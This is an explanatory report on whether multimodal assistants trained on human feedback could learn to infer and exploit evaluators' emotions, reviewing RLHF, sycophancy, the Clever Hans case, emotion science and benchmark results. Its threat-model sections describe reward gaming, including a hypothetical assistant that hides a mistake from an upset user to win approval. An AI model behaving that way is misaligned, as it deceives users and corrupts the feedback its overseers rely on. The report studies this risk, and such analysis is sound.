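# Risks when multimodal assistants infer the emotional state of their evaluators

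## Who evaluates an assistant, and which setups expose their feelings to it

A multimodal assistant is an AI system that takes in sound, images or video as well as text. When someone talks to one aloud, it receives their tone of voice and pauses along with their words, and perhaps their face if the camera is on. These are cues, which are observable signs that may indicate something about how the speaker feels. Emotion inference means estimating a person's feelings from cues. The speaker often also judges the assistant, by scoring an answer or tapping a thumbs-up, and developers may train later versions on such judgements. In this report, an evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an assistant a developer records or uses in training.

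Training that rewards a model for favourable judgements could also reward it for detecting the evaluator's feelings and appealing to them, even if its answers get no better. This can happen only where the model observes the evaluator, and in much of current practice it does not.

### From a judgement to a reward

The standard way to train on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

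Evaluators give their preferences as ratings or comparisons. A rating is a score for a single answer, for instance from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes also saying how much better it is. Comparisons are the more common basis for training, according to Lambert, and even where people could choose among eight grades of preference, developers reduced each choice to a win or loss before training. An answer can win without being correct if it looks better than the other one.

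People cannot score every answer that training produces, so the reward model stands in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another is 50% if their scores are equal and about 88% if the first leads by 2. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score, which is the reward, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people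 want and hard optimisation against it ends up exploiting its errors. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs, and the rankings that trained the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model judged those outputs. Evaluators preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences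 of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Anything that consistently sways such a group can therefore end up in the reward.

### Raters, testers and users

Contractors of this kind are paid raters, who work from written instructions. Testers do a different job. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. It describes in-house experts, who talk to each new model before launch, and red teamers, who probe the more capable models for harmful behaviour. Their findings mainly inform the decision to release a model and need not be used in a reward. But if a company chooses between candidate models by what its testers liked, it still selects for whatever pleased them.

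Ordinary users are the largest group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies have good reasons to want their feedback, since it costs nothing, serves the commercial interest in satisfied customers and allows personalisation. The update that OpenAI described had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating a response may also let the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

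In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to estimate how likely a response was to receive a heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. They then used the model's estimate as part of the reward in later training.

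Hearts, thumbs, scores and choices between two answers are explicit feedback, because people give them as judgements. (Han and colleagues use "implicit" more loosely and apply it to hearts.) Feedback is implicit when somebody uses a person's reaction as a judgement although the person did not offer it as one. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of robots and simulated agents, counts facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures as implicit feedback as long as the person does not mean them as communication. Participants in the study watched an agent at work and knew only that a camera was recording their reactions for research.

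Text chats contain implicit feedback too. A user who rephrases a request has in effect rejected the first answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects such feedback from software engineers' conversations with a coding assistant. A language model labels each reply as positive or negative and records separately whether the user's verdict was fair, since engineers sometimes reject work that followed their instructions. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) bases its reward for a recommendation chatbot partly on shifts in the user's sentiment, so the reward comes close to measuring how the user feels. Papers disagree about how useful such signals are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), an analysis of public chat logs, calls them noisy, while *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clear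 gains from training on users' own conversations and proposes extending the approach to more modalities.

### Words for feelings

Psychologists use "affect" to mean feelings of any kind. An emotion is brief and usually about something, such as annoyance at a wrong answer. A mood lasts longer and often isn't about anything in particular. An expression is behaviour in the face, voice or posture that may accompany a feeling, and people can suppress or fake it.

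Valence and arousal are two scales for describing affect without naming an emotion. Valence is how pleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Fury and boredom both have negative valence, but fury has much higher arousal. Elation is also higher in arousal than contentment, though both are pleasant. An emotion-inference system may return a label such as "angry" or a position on the two scales.

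The difference between emotion and mood matters for training. An evaluator may give a lower score out of annoyance at a wrong answer or because of a bad mood after a poor night's sleep, and only the annoyance is information about the answer. Expressions are also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and a reaction may come some time after the event that caused it, or before it in anticipation.

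### Four setups, one question

Setups differ in whether the model observes the person whose judgement trains it, and this determines whether that person's feelings can reach the model.

**A rater scores finished transcripts.** The InstructGPT contractors ranked outputs this way. The model produces its answers before the rater reads them and never observes the rater, so it cannot adjust to how a particular rater feels that day. This classic form of human feedback therefore avoids the risk, though a model trained on it can still learn what pleases raters on average, including flattery.

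Evaluating speech instead of text does not by itself expose the evaluator's feelings to the assistant. *SDiaReward* (2026) presents a reward model for spoken dialogue, trained on 11,000 preference pairs that contain 200 hours of speech. The assistant cannot observe a person who compares two finished recordings. A recording may contain the voice of a distressed user, but that user is not the one giving the score.

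**A rater talks to the model and then scores it.** In this setup, the model has partial access to the rater's behavior. Lambert shows an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which a rater converses with the model and picks between two candidate replies. When raters also judge the earlier turns, the conversation normally continues from the reply they picked. Typed messages contain slight cues to the rater's feelings, such as a curt phrase or a repeated request. Speech would contain more. In both cases, the model receives the cues before it produces the next reply to be scored, so it could adjust that reply in response.

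One remedy is to have someone other than the prompt's author score the responses. Lambert lists whether to do this as an open question about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Splitting the roles is awkward in practice because a conversation of several turns has to continue in real time, without waiting for a second person's verdict.

**A user is on a live voice or video call.** Among common products, these calls expose the most of a user's feelings to the assistant. According to OpenAI's *GPT Live FAQ*, ChatGPT's Live voice mode takes no video, but its Advanced mode lets eligible subscribers share live video from a phone. Companies may also train on the recordings. OpenAI's *Voice Dictation FAQ* says the company may train on dictation audio if consumers choose to share it, and the same setting covers voice conversations. Mistral AI's *Do you use my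 voice messages to train your models* says this training is on by default for consumer plans, but users can opt out. ConductAtlas's copy of the Gemini terms says that Google may use audio, live video and screen recordings to train generative models if the user turns on a setting, and that human reviewers look at some of them. Google's privacy notice (Google, 2026) also mentions human reviewers.

None of the passages in these notices describes a reward computed from a user's voice or face, and "train" covers many uses, including better speech recognition. The camera may be pointed at an object instead of the user's face. Some voice systems also turn speech into text before the language model receives it, which discards pitch and most hesitation. The risk can arise on a call only if the model receives the sound or image itself, and the same user's judgement is used in training along with the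 reply it was about.

**A wearable streams body signals.** A wristband could supply heart rate or skin conductance, which reflects the small changes in sweating that go with arousal. The model would then observe signals that the evaluator can hardly control and may not notice. Cui and colleagues mention earlier work that used biomagnetic signals, the body's faint magnetic fields, as implicit feedback. For assistants, this setup is best treated as a possibility that existing hardware allows.

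If the developer in either of the last two setups uses implicit feedback, computing the reward from the user's face or pulse, the emotional cue is itself the score rather than a predictor of a later one. A model scored on smiles then raises its reward by making the user smile more.

### Clever Hans

Evaluators can reveal their reactions without knowing it. The best-known example is Hans, a horse owned by a German named von Osten. In the early twentieth century, Hans seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst examined him and reported in 1907 that Hans was responding to cues his questioners gave unknowingly.

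In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner did not know the answer | Right when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 trials |
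| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Hans depended on the questioner, so Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders to find out how. Hans got 6% right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 in which he could. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without meaning to when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst then asked for the sum of 3 and 4, kept still until the count reached 14, and jerked his head on purpose. Hans tapped 14.

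Two controls showed that Hans relied on the questioner's head movements. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans could still see the movements, but they carried no information about it. Blinders kept him from seeing the questioner at all. Blinding an assistant likewise means preventing it from observing its evaluator's reactions. With smaller blinders, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had seen the questioner, and the horse got 72% of those right. Von Osten had counted such trials as unseen, which made it look as though Hans needed no visual signs.

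Pfungst's trials show that a learner can exploit signals that evaluators give unknowingly and onlookers miss, and that its performance then looks like competence. The parallel with assistants is limited because the head jerk gave away the answer, whether or not it expressed any feeling. Showing that evaluators also reveal their feelings unknowingly, and that a model would benefit from using them, requires separate evidence.

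### The argument in five premises

The case for the risk rests on five premises. In a setup where any one of them is false, the conclusion does not follow.

1. **Cues carry affect.** The evaluator's face, voice or body signals have to vary with what the evaluator feels, consistently enough to tell one state from another.

2. **Models can extract it.** An assistant has to recover that information from live sound, video or sensor data. How accurately current models do so is an empirical matter.

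3. **Affect predicts approval.** Approval is the favourable judgement itself, such as a high score or a thumbs-up. Knowing how the evaluator feels has to improve a forecast of that judgement beyond what the question and the answer already reveal.

4. **Training rewards using it.** Replies that make use of the cues have to earn more than replies that ignore them. This can happen through reading, where the model changes an answer because of what the cues suggest about the evaluator's affect, or through steering, where it acts so as to change that affect and thereby the approval. Williams and colleagues hold that any system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of the reward.

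5. **The resulting behaviour is harmful.** Much reading is ordinary tact, such as a shorter answer for someone who sounds rushed. The premise needs cases of another kind, for example an assistant that leaves out a mistake because the user already sounds upset, and gets a thumbs-up for it.

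## What faces, voices and bodies reveal about feelings

Psychologists have studied the first premise, that cues reveal how people feel, since long before multimodal assistants existed, and they still disagree about much of it. How well it holds depends on the cue and on whether the aim is to name an emotion or only to tell how pleased or worked up somebody is.

### Two accounts of the face

Basic-emotion theory, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that certain emotions evolved together with their own facial expressions. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, though recent versions include twenty or more. Each emotion has a prototype, a typical set of muscle movements, such as furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips for anger. The theory allows for some variation around the prototype and attributes larger departures to something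 other than the emotion, such as an effort to hide it or a display rule, a social norm about what feelings to show.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has developed the rival account, the theory of constructed emotion. In this theory, "anger" is a name for many different episodes that share no common facial expression. An angry person may scowl, laugh or show no expression, depending on what would help in the situation. On this view, the variation is part of the emotion, and an observer who doesn't know the situation can't tell from the face what the person feels.

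Both camps have looked for evidence in remote societies. The Paul Ekman Group argues on its website that people in very different cultures match posed faces to the same emotion words, and that this result has been replicated nearly 200 times. It adds that people in rural India and the United States also agreed when they could describe the faces freely. But *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that when other researchers showed Trobriand Islanders photographs Ekman had taken elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, the islanders did not label the faces as he had. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little sign of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania.

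Most of this evidence is about how people read faces. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, point out that researchers have often confused this with the question of what faces people make when they feel something. Only evidence about the faces people make bears directly on the premise. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in a small, remote society. For better-studied populations, the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* finds that spontaneous expressions of happiness, sadness and fear are fairly consistent but vary in frequency and intensity. East Asian groups, for instance, tended to tone them down.

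A large study that Bownds (2020) quotes found 16 patterns of facial expression associated with particular occasions, such as weddings and fireworks. About 70% of the variation in these associations was common to all 12 world regions examined. This is good evidence of regularity in behaviour, but it does not establish what people were feeling, since many people smile at weddings they are not enjoying.

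### How often the predicted face appears

The more direct test is to provoke an emotion in people and film them. Participants watch a film clip or encounter some other trigger, and usually report what they felt. Researchers then identify which facial muscles moved. The standard method is the Facial Action Coding System, which assigns a number to every visible movement without interpreting it.

Barrett and colleagues asked how often people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion (reliability) and whether that face appears only with that emotion (specificity). For reliability, they used a meta-analysis by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. People made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and the figure ranged from 11% to 35% across the six emotions. The correlation between the strength of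 the emotion and that of the expression was 0.31.

The later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), separates complete expressions from partial ones. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, and counting partial expressions raised this to 23%. The correlation between emotion and expression was 0.30, and the link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

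*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects in that field and in personality research. It also objects that the main analyses left out some studies, including those of amusement and those that compared each person with themselves. The second omission matters because some people have more expressive faces than others, and comparing a person's calm face with the same person's angry face removes that difference.

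The two sides are applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for psychology, yet it means that the strength of the feeling accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the face. Whether that is a lot depends on the use. Suppose an evaluator is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, scowls in 22 of those, and also scowls in 45 of the other 900 out of concentration or doubt. These figures are invented, except for the 22% rate of scowling when angry. A scowl then raises the chance of anger from 10% to 33%. An observer who concluded "angry" from every scowl would be wrong two times in three. A system that became a little more careful after each scowl would be acting on real information, and that is enough for training that works by small statistical advantages.

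This example uses an invented false-alarm rate because, as Barrett and colleagues note, most studies do not report one. Research on smiles suggests that the rate can be high. People can deliberately produce even the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to show real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. It isn't clear whether a rater alone with a talking assistant behaves like someone with an audience.

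Pleasure does not always produce a smile. For *More than just smiling* (2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues filmed 163 Dutch speakers recounting times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight of the emotions. Nine had expressions that did not significantly involve smiling (interest went with a turn of the head), and five, including admiration, had no distinctive facial action. An evaluator who finds an answer interesting may therefore look very different from one who finds it funny, though both might rate it highly.

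In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, an overview of recent research, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) argue that expressions carry information about a person's state, sometimes unintentionally, but are not a direct readout of it, because people regulate their expressions to varying degrees. One of the contributions they summarise, a synthesis of 49 neuroscience articles, found that feeling and expression can be partly independent of each other.

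### The problem of the correct answer

All of these percentages depend on someone having decided what the person felt, which no instrument can measure. Researchers get their labels from actors who were told which emotion to portray, from observers who watch a clip and name the emotion they see, or from the people themselves. Sometimes the experimenter just assumes that a film about snakes caused fear. Barrett and colleagues conclude that every label depends to some degree on human judgement, so "accuracy" in this field means agreement with a particular judge.

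Observers and the people they watch can disagree about what those people feel in ordinary cases. If a tester smiles politely while an assistant gets the same thing wrong for the third time, an observer with the sound off might write "happy", while the tester would report annoyance. Observers' answers also change with context. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, one group of participants rated actors' photographs both on their own and with the scenario the actor had been given, and their inferences shifted with the scenario.

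Self-report is an imperfect measure of what someone felt, because people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. The procedure can also require participants to make further judgements. For the clips used in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, Chinese and Dutch participants retold an emotional memory, rated how strongly they had felt the emotion while telling it, and then picked the few seconds they thought showed it best.

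This matters more for judging claims about emotion-inference software than for the risk itself. A system trained on observers' labels learns what people appear to feel, so it may score well while reproducing the observers' mistakes. But a model trained on approval doesn't need to identify annoyance. If a certain tightening of the mouth tends to come before low scores, the model can learn to use it whether or not psychologists could say what it expresses.

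### Why acted clips give flattering results

Much research has used actors because they supply the clearest labels. In *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025) checked whether recent articles on the basic emotions had used posed or spontaneous expressions. In the journal *Emotion*, 84% used posed expressions and 12% used spontaneous ones. In *Transactions on Affective Computing*, where many engineers publish, 46% used posed expressions and 54% used spontaneous ones.

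People asked to look angry make the face they believe goes with anger. Barrett and colleagues compared studies of such poses with the meta-analysis of spontaneous faces and found that the poses matched the textbook prototypes much more closely. The actor, the person labelling the clip and the software therefore all rely on the same stereotype. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* likens reading posed faces to reading a "human emoticon". How closely poses match the prototypes depends partly on how little detail the instructions give. When professional actors responded to detailed scenarios instead of single emotion words, they expressed only three of 13 emotion categories (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency.

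Spontaneous facial expressions are harder for both people and software to recognize than posed ones. Kim and colleagues put typical recognition rates for spontaneous expressions at 15% to 65% for human observers and 50% to 70% for software. The ranges come from different studies with different sets of emotions, so they don't show that software is better than people.

Even the simpler job of detecting which facial muscles moved gets harder outside the studio. According to Barrett and colleagues, the best algorithms agreed with expert coders about 99% of the time on posed, well-lit, front-facing pictures from the collection they had trained on, and about 90% on similar pictures from other collections. In a 2017 contest on everyday images, accuracy was below 83%. Software has improved since then, but pictures from the training collection are likely to remain the easiest and everyday images the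 hardest. A current model's score therefore means little unless the reader knows where the test clips came from.

In everyday work, such as reading a mediocre paragraph about tax law, an evaluator will usually reveal less than the people in studies of "spontaneous" expression. Most of the databases that Kim and colleagues review show people watching emotional films in a laboratory. Manokara and colleagues used the seconds that participants themselves had picked as their most expressive.

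### What a voice gives away

Emotional arousal changes the voice because it affects breathing and muscle tension. In speech, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, and the throat and mouth then shape the sound, so arousal alters several measurable properties at once.

Pitch depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate, roughly 120 times a second for a typical man and 200 for a typical woman. Tenser folds and stronger breath pressure raise pitch, and stronger breath pressure also makes the voice louder. Speech rate is the number of syllables a person produces per second, and analysts often measure pauses along with it. Voice quality, such as breathy, pressed or creaky, depends on how firmly the vocal folds close and how regularly they vibrate. A pressed voice has more energy at high frequencies, so it sounds sharper even at the same loudness.

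Loudness, pitch and speed tend to rise together when a speaker is agitated and fall together when a speaker is tired or dejected, which makes arousal comparatively easy to hear. Valence is harder to hear because pleasant and unpleasant states can have the same physical effects. Fury and elation both raise the voice, while contentment and gloom can both lower it. Some vocal cues do reflect valence. Smiling slightly shortens the vocal tract and brightens the sound, and the melody of a phrase can signal sarcasm or delight. But these cues are subtler than those for arousal and differ more between languages and speakers. Listeners usually get valence from the words. A multimodal assistant also has the words, so it can detect displeasure from a transcript and use the tone to estimate how strong it is.

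Vocal cues to emotion can also mislead. People speak louder in a noisy room, get hoarse with a cold, and sound louder on a recording when they move closer to the microphone. A high voice may just be a person's normal voice. Most of the useful information is in how a voice differs from the speaker's usual one, which a system can estimate only after hearing some of their ordinary speech.

### Heart rate, sweat and the search for bodily patterns

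Heart rate and sweating depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the body without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest. Heart rate responds to both branches. It rises with excitement, but also when a person stands up or drinks coffee.

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between beats. A healthy heart at rest is slightly irregular, chiefly because it speeds up and slows down with each breath, and the parasympathetic branch causes most of this breathing-related change. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 40, which gives about 51 milliseconds. The value often falls under stress, though it also depends heavily on age, fitness and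 breathing.

Skin conductance is how easily a tiny current passes between two electrodes on the skin. It changes with the activity of sweat glands that only the sympathetic branch of the nervous system controls, so it is a more specific measure of arousal than heart rate. Researchers separate its slowly changing level from brief responses, which begin a second or more after a triggering event.

There is a similar dispute about the body. Some researchers hold that each emotion prepares the body for a different kind of action and so has its own autonomic pattern. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* sets out this view. Siegel, Sands and colleagues, including Barrett, tested it in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (2018), a meta-analysis of 202 laboratory studies. The table gives some of the average changes from baseline they found, in standard deviations.

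| Induced state | Heart rate | Heart-rate variability | Skin conductance response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.45 |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Sadness | 0.36 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

The skin response rose by similar amounts in all five emotions and did not clearly rise in the neutral condition, so it distinguishes emotion from a neutral state but hardly one emotion from another. No change in heart-rate variability was statistically distinguishable from zero.

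Siegel and colleagues also tested whether combining measures would work where single measures had failed. A classifier given the pattern of bodily changes chose the right category out of six in 31.5% of cases, compared with about 17% by chance. It did best on anger. This is a limited guide to what a wearable could do, because the classifier used averages from whole studies, not data from individuals, and more than half of the values were missing and had to be estimated. Defenders of distinct bodily patterns can also reply that watching a film clip in a laboratory is too mild to produce them. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to expect a wristband to tell an annoyed evaluator from an amused one.

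Valence is not much easier to read from the body. *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* cites a meta-analysis in which positive emotions produced weak, variable bodily responses or none, and infers that body signals could at most reveal negative feelings. This conflicts somewhat with the clear skin response to happiness in the table, but neither result provides a reliable way to tell positive feelings from negative ones.

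### Taking a pulse with a camera

A system can measure an evaluator's heart rate from video of their face, without a wearable sensor. Each heartbeat sends a wave of blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin darkens very slightly with every beat. A camera records this change, although it is too small for people to see.

Software locates the face and averages the colour over an area of skin such as the forehead or cheeks. Averaging thousands of pixels reduces the camera's random noise. The program repeats this for every frame to produce a wavy line, then removes any variation too slow or too fast to be a pulse. If the strongest remaining rhythm repeats 1.2 times a second, the heart rate is 72 beats a minute. Better methods compare the red, green and blue channels, because a head movement or a flickering lamp changes the three in different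 proportions than blood does.

The signal is fragile. Talking moves the face, video compression discards the kind of faint colour change that the method needs, and darker skin reflects less of the light that carries the signal. Heart-rate variability is even harder to get because it requires the timing of each beat, and at 30 frames a second the frames are 33 milliseconds apart, not much less than the differences to be measured. Frame rate also limits what assistants can detect. Recovering a rhythm takes more than two samples per cycle, so a model that receives one frame a second cannot extract a normal pulse from the colour of the face, however capable it is.

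### From the laboratory to daily life

Detecting stress is a more modest aim than naming emotions, and body signals are better suited to it because stress involves high arousal. In a typical laboratory study, volunteers rest and then do mental arithmetic under time pressure or give a speech to an unfriendly panel. Detectors often do well in these studies, where the two conditions differ sharply, the volunteers mostly sit still, and researchers label the data by the task scheduled at the time.

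Detecting stress from body signals tends to be less accurate in ordinary life than in the laboratory. Climbing stairs or sitting in a hot room produces much the same signals as a difficult meeting, and sensors slip. The stress labels come from short phone questionnaires, which people answer late or skip, and everyday stress is usually milder than the laboratory kind. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both worse detection and worse labels, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

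Accuracy also depends on whether the system was trained on data from the person it is assessing. If a researcher divides recordings at random, segments from one volunteer end up in both the training and the test data, and the software can use that volunteer's resting pulse to improve its results. Testing only on people excluded from the training data is stricter, and results are usually lower. Bodily responses differ between people in ways that would make a general rule unreliable. In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, inducing fear hardly changed heart rate in student samples but raised it considerably in samples from the wider community.

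Evaluators' conditions fall somewhere between those of the laboratory and daily life. Evaluators mostly sit at a desk, so the effects of exertion, such as climbing stairs, are less likely to be mistaken for emotion. But their feelings about an answer are likely to be weaker than those a hostile panel provokes in a laboratory. The system has no baseline for a paid rater it encounters only once. A subscriber who talks to the same assistant every day is much easier to read if the assistant keeps a record of how that person normally sounds.

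## How accurately current multimodal models infer emotion

The second premise is that a model can infer an evaluator's feelings from live sound or video. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking models to pick an emotion from a list after giving them a short recorded clip. Scores published in 2025 and 2026 range from barely above chance to about 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences between the tests, especially in whether the speaker's words reveal the emotion.

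### What reaches the language model

Many voice products are cascades, in which one program transcribes the speech, a language model answers the transcript, and another program reads the answer aloud. If a user sighs, waits two seconds and says "fine", the transcript is just "fine". Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou point out in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) that a cascade cannot act on the voice at all.

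A speech-native model processes audio without first transcribing it. Its audio encoder, a neural network trained on recordings, cuts the sound into short slices and turns each slice into a list of numbers. The language model processes these lists much as it processes words, so pitch, loudness and hesitation can influence the reply. How much of this information reaches the language model depends on what the encoder learned to preserve. Training for transcription does little to make an encoder preserve tone, since a sentence has the same correct transcript whether it is spoken angrily or cheerfully.

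*When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "Well done—now we're both trapped" in an angry voice. Whisper, a widely used transcription model, relies on the words, which leads to a prediction of "happy". HuBERT and WavLM, which were trained on audio without transcripts, detect the anger, but they mix information about tone with information about speech sounds, which makes the prediction ambiguous.

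Video models usually receive a sample of still frames, which an image encoder converts into numbers. An expression that appears and disappears between two sampled frames is lost. Some models that accept video process only the images, so they cannot detect a tense voice even when the clip has sound.

### Scores on the main benchmarks

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 short video clips, with a list of possible labels for each. The eight tasks include recognising acted emotions, naming several emotions at once, and judging what a speaker intends. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recognition score, 39.3%, against an average of 29.4%. The lists differ in length between tasks, so no single chance level applies to these scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other commercial models received the clips without sound. Audio-Reasoner, a much smaller model that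 received the sound but no picture, scored 38.1%. Five experts checked a sample of the automatic marking and largely agreed with it, but their check does not provide a human score for the clips.

*EmoBench-M* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 13 tasks. In twelve of them, the model chooses among two to eight labels, and in the other it explains why people laughed. Random guessing averages 25.4 points. In an updated version of the paper, Gemini 3.0 Pro averages 70.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averages 66.5. Gemini's scores range from 62.3 on emotion in conversations to 80.0 on humour, sarcasm and laughter, but recognising that a talk is funny is a different task from recognising how a listener feels. Hu and colleagues consider even the best models well below human level.

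The jump from 39.3% to 70.5 comes mostly from the difference between the tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 36.3% on the first and 62.3 on the second. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues kept a clip only if the majority of three reviewers agreed with its original label, which removes the ambiguous cases. They also gave the Gemini models the audio.

The third video benchmark, MMLA, covers six aspects of conversation, including emotion. *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws its emotion clips from a television series, with seven labels, and from improvised scenes between actors, with six. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best overall score among models without extra training, at 52.6%, and scored 51.2% and 45.8% on the two emotion sets. Training on labelled clips from the same sources raised the best emotion scores to 68.8% and 61.5%.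 The paper quotes human scores only for recognising intentions, which were 85.5% on one set and 71.0% on a harder one.

*VocalAffectBench* (2026) tested six models on sound alone, using 273 English recordings from 51 speaker accounts, with 39 clips for each of seven labels. The models averaged 35.5% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 46.5%. On average, they correctly labelled 75.6% of neutral clips, 15.4% of fear clips and 10.7% of surprise clips, which implies an average of about 37% for anger, disgust, happiness and sadness.

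| Benchmark and date | Labels | Chance | Best score without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLA, television clips, April 2025 | 7 | 14.3% | 63.2% (Qwen2-VL-72B and LLaVA-OV-72B) |
| MMLA, improvised scenes, April 2025 | 6 | 16.7% | 45.8% (GPT-4o) |
| MME-Emotion, August 2025 | differ by task | differs by task | 39.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| EmoBench-M, updated version of a 2025 paper | 2 to 8 | 25.4 | 70.5 (Gemini 3.0 Pro) |
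| VocalAffectBench, August 2026 | 7 | 14.3% | 46.5% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

Distinguishing seven emotions may be a harder test than the risk requires, since a model could benefit from knowing only whether an evaluator is pleased. *VocalAffectBench* therefore also groups the labels into positive, neutral and negative, leaving out surprise, and finds an accuracy of 50.9%. Four of the six remaining emotions are negative, so if every clip counts equally, a program that always answered "negative" would do better, scoring 67%. The models seem to answer "neutral" when they are unsure, which is often correct for an evaluator who shows little feeling.

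These scores are all for models from before autumn 2026, and newer ones probably do better. Earlier gains were gradual. On EmoBench-M, Google's Flash models scored 61.3 in version 1.5, 62.3 in version 2.0 and 65.5 in version 3.0. Evidence on whether extra reasoning helps is mixed. A "thinking" version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.6 on EmoBench-M, slightly less than the ordinary version, but Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found on a different benchmark that models which reasoned in more steps tended to score higher.

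The benchmark clips come from television series, acted scenes, talks and online videos, and none shows a person judging an AI system. A benchmark score is therefore better evidence of whether a model can detect a clear expression than of how often it would correctly infer an evaluator's emotion.

### How much comes from the words

People who sound angry usually say angry things, so a model can do well on many emotion tests from the words alone. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that the words of a recording can match or beat its acoustic features for recognising emotion. MMLA's results are similar. After training on the television clips, the best text-only model scored 66.2% and the best model with video scored 68.8%. Video helped more in the improvised scenes, where the scores were 52.1% and 61.5%.

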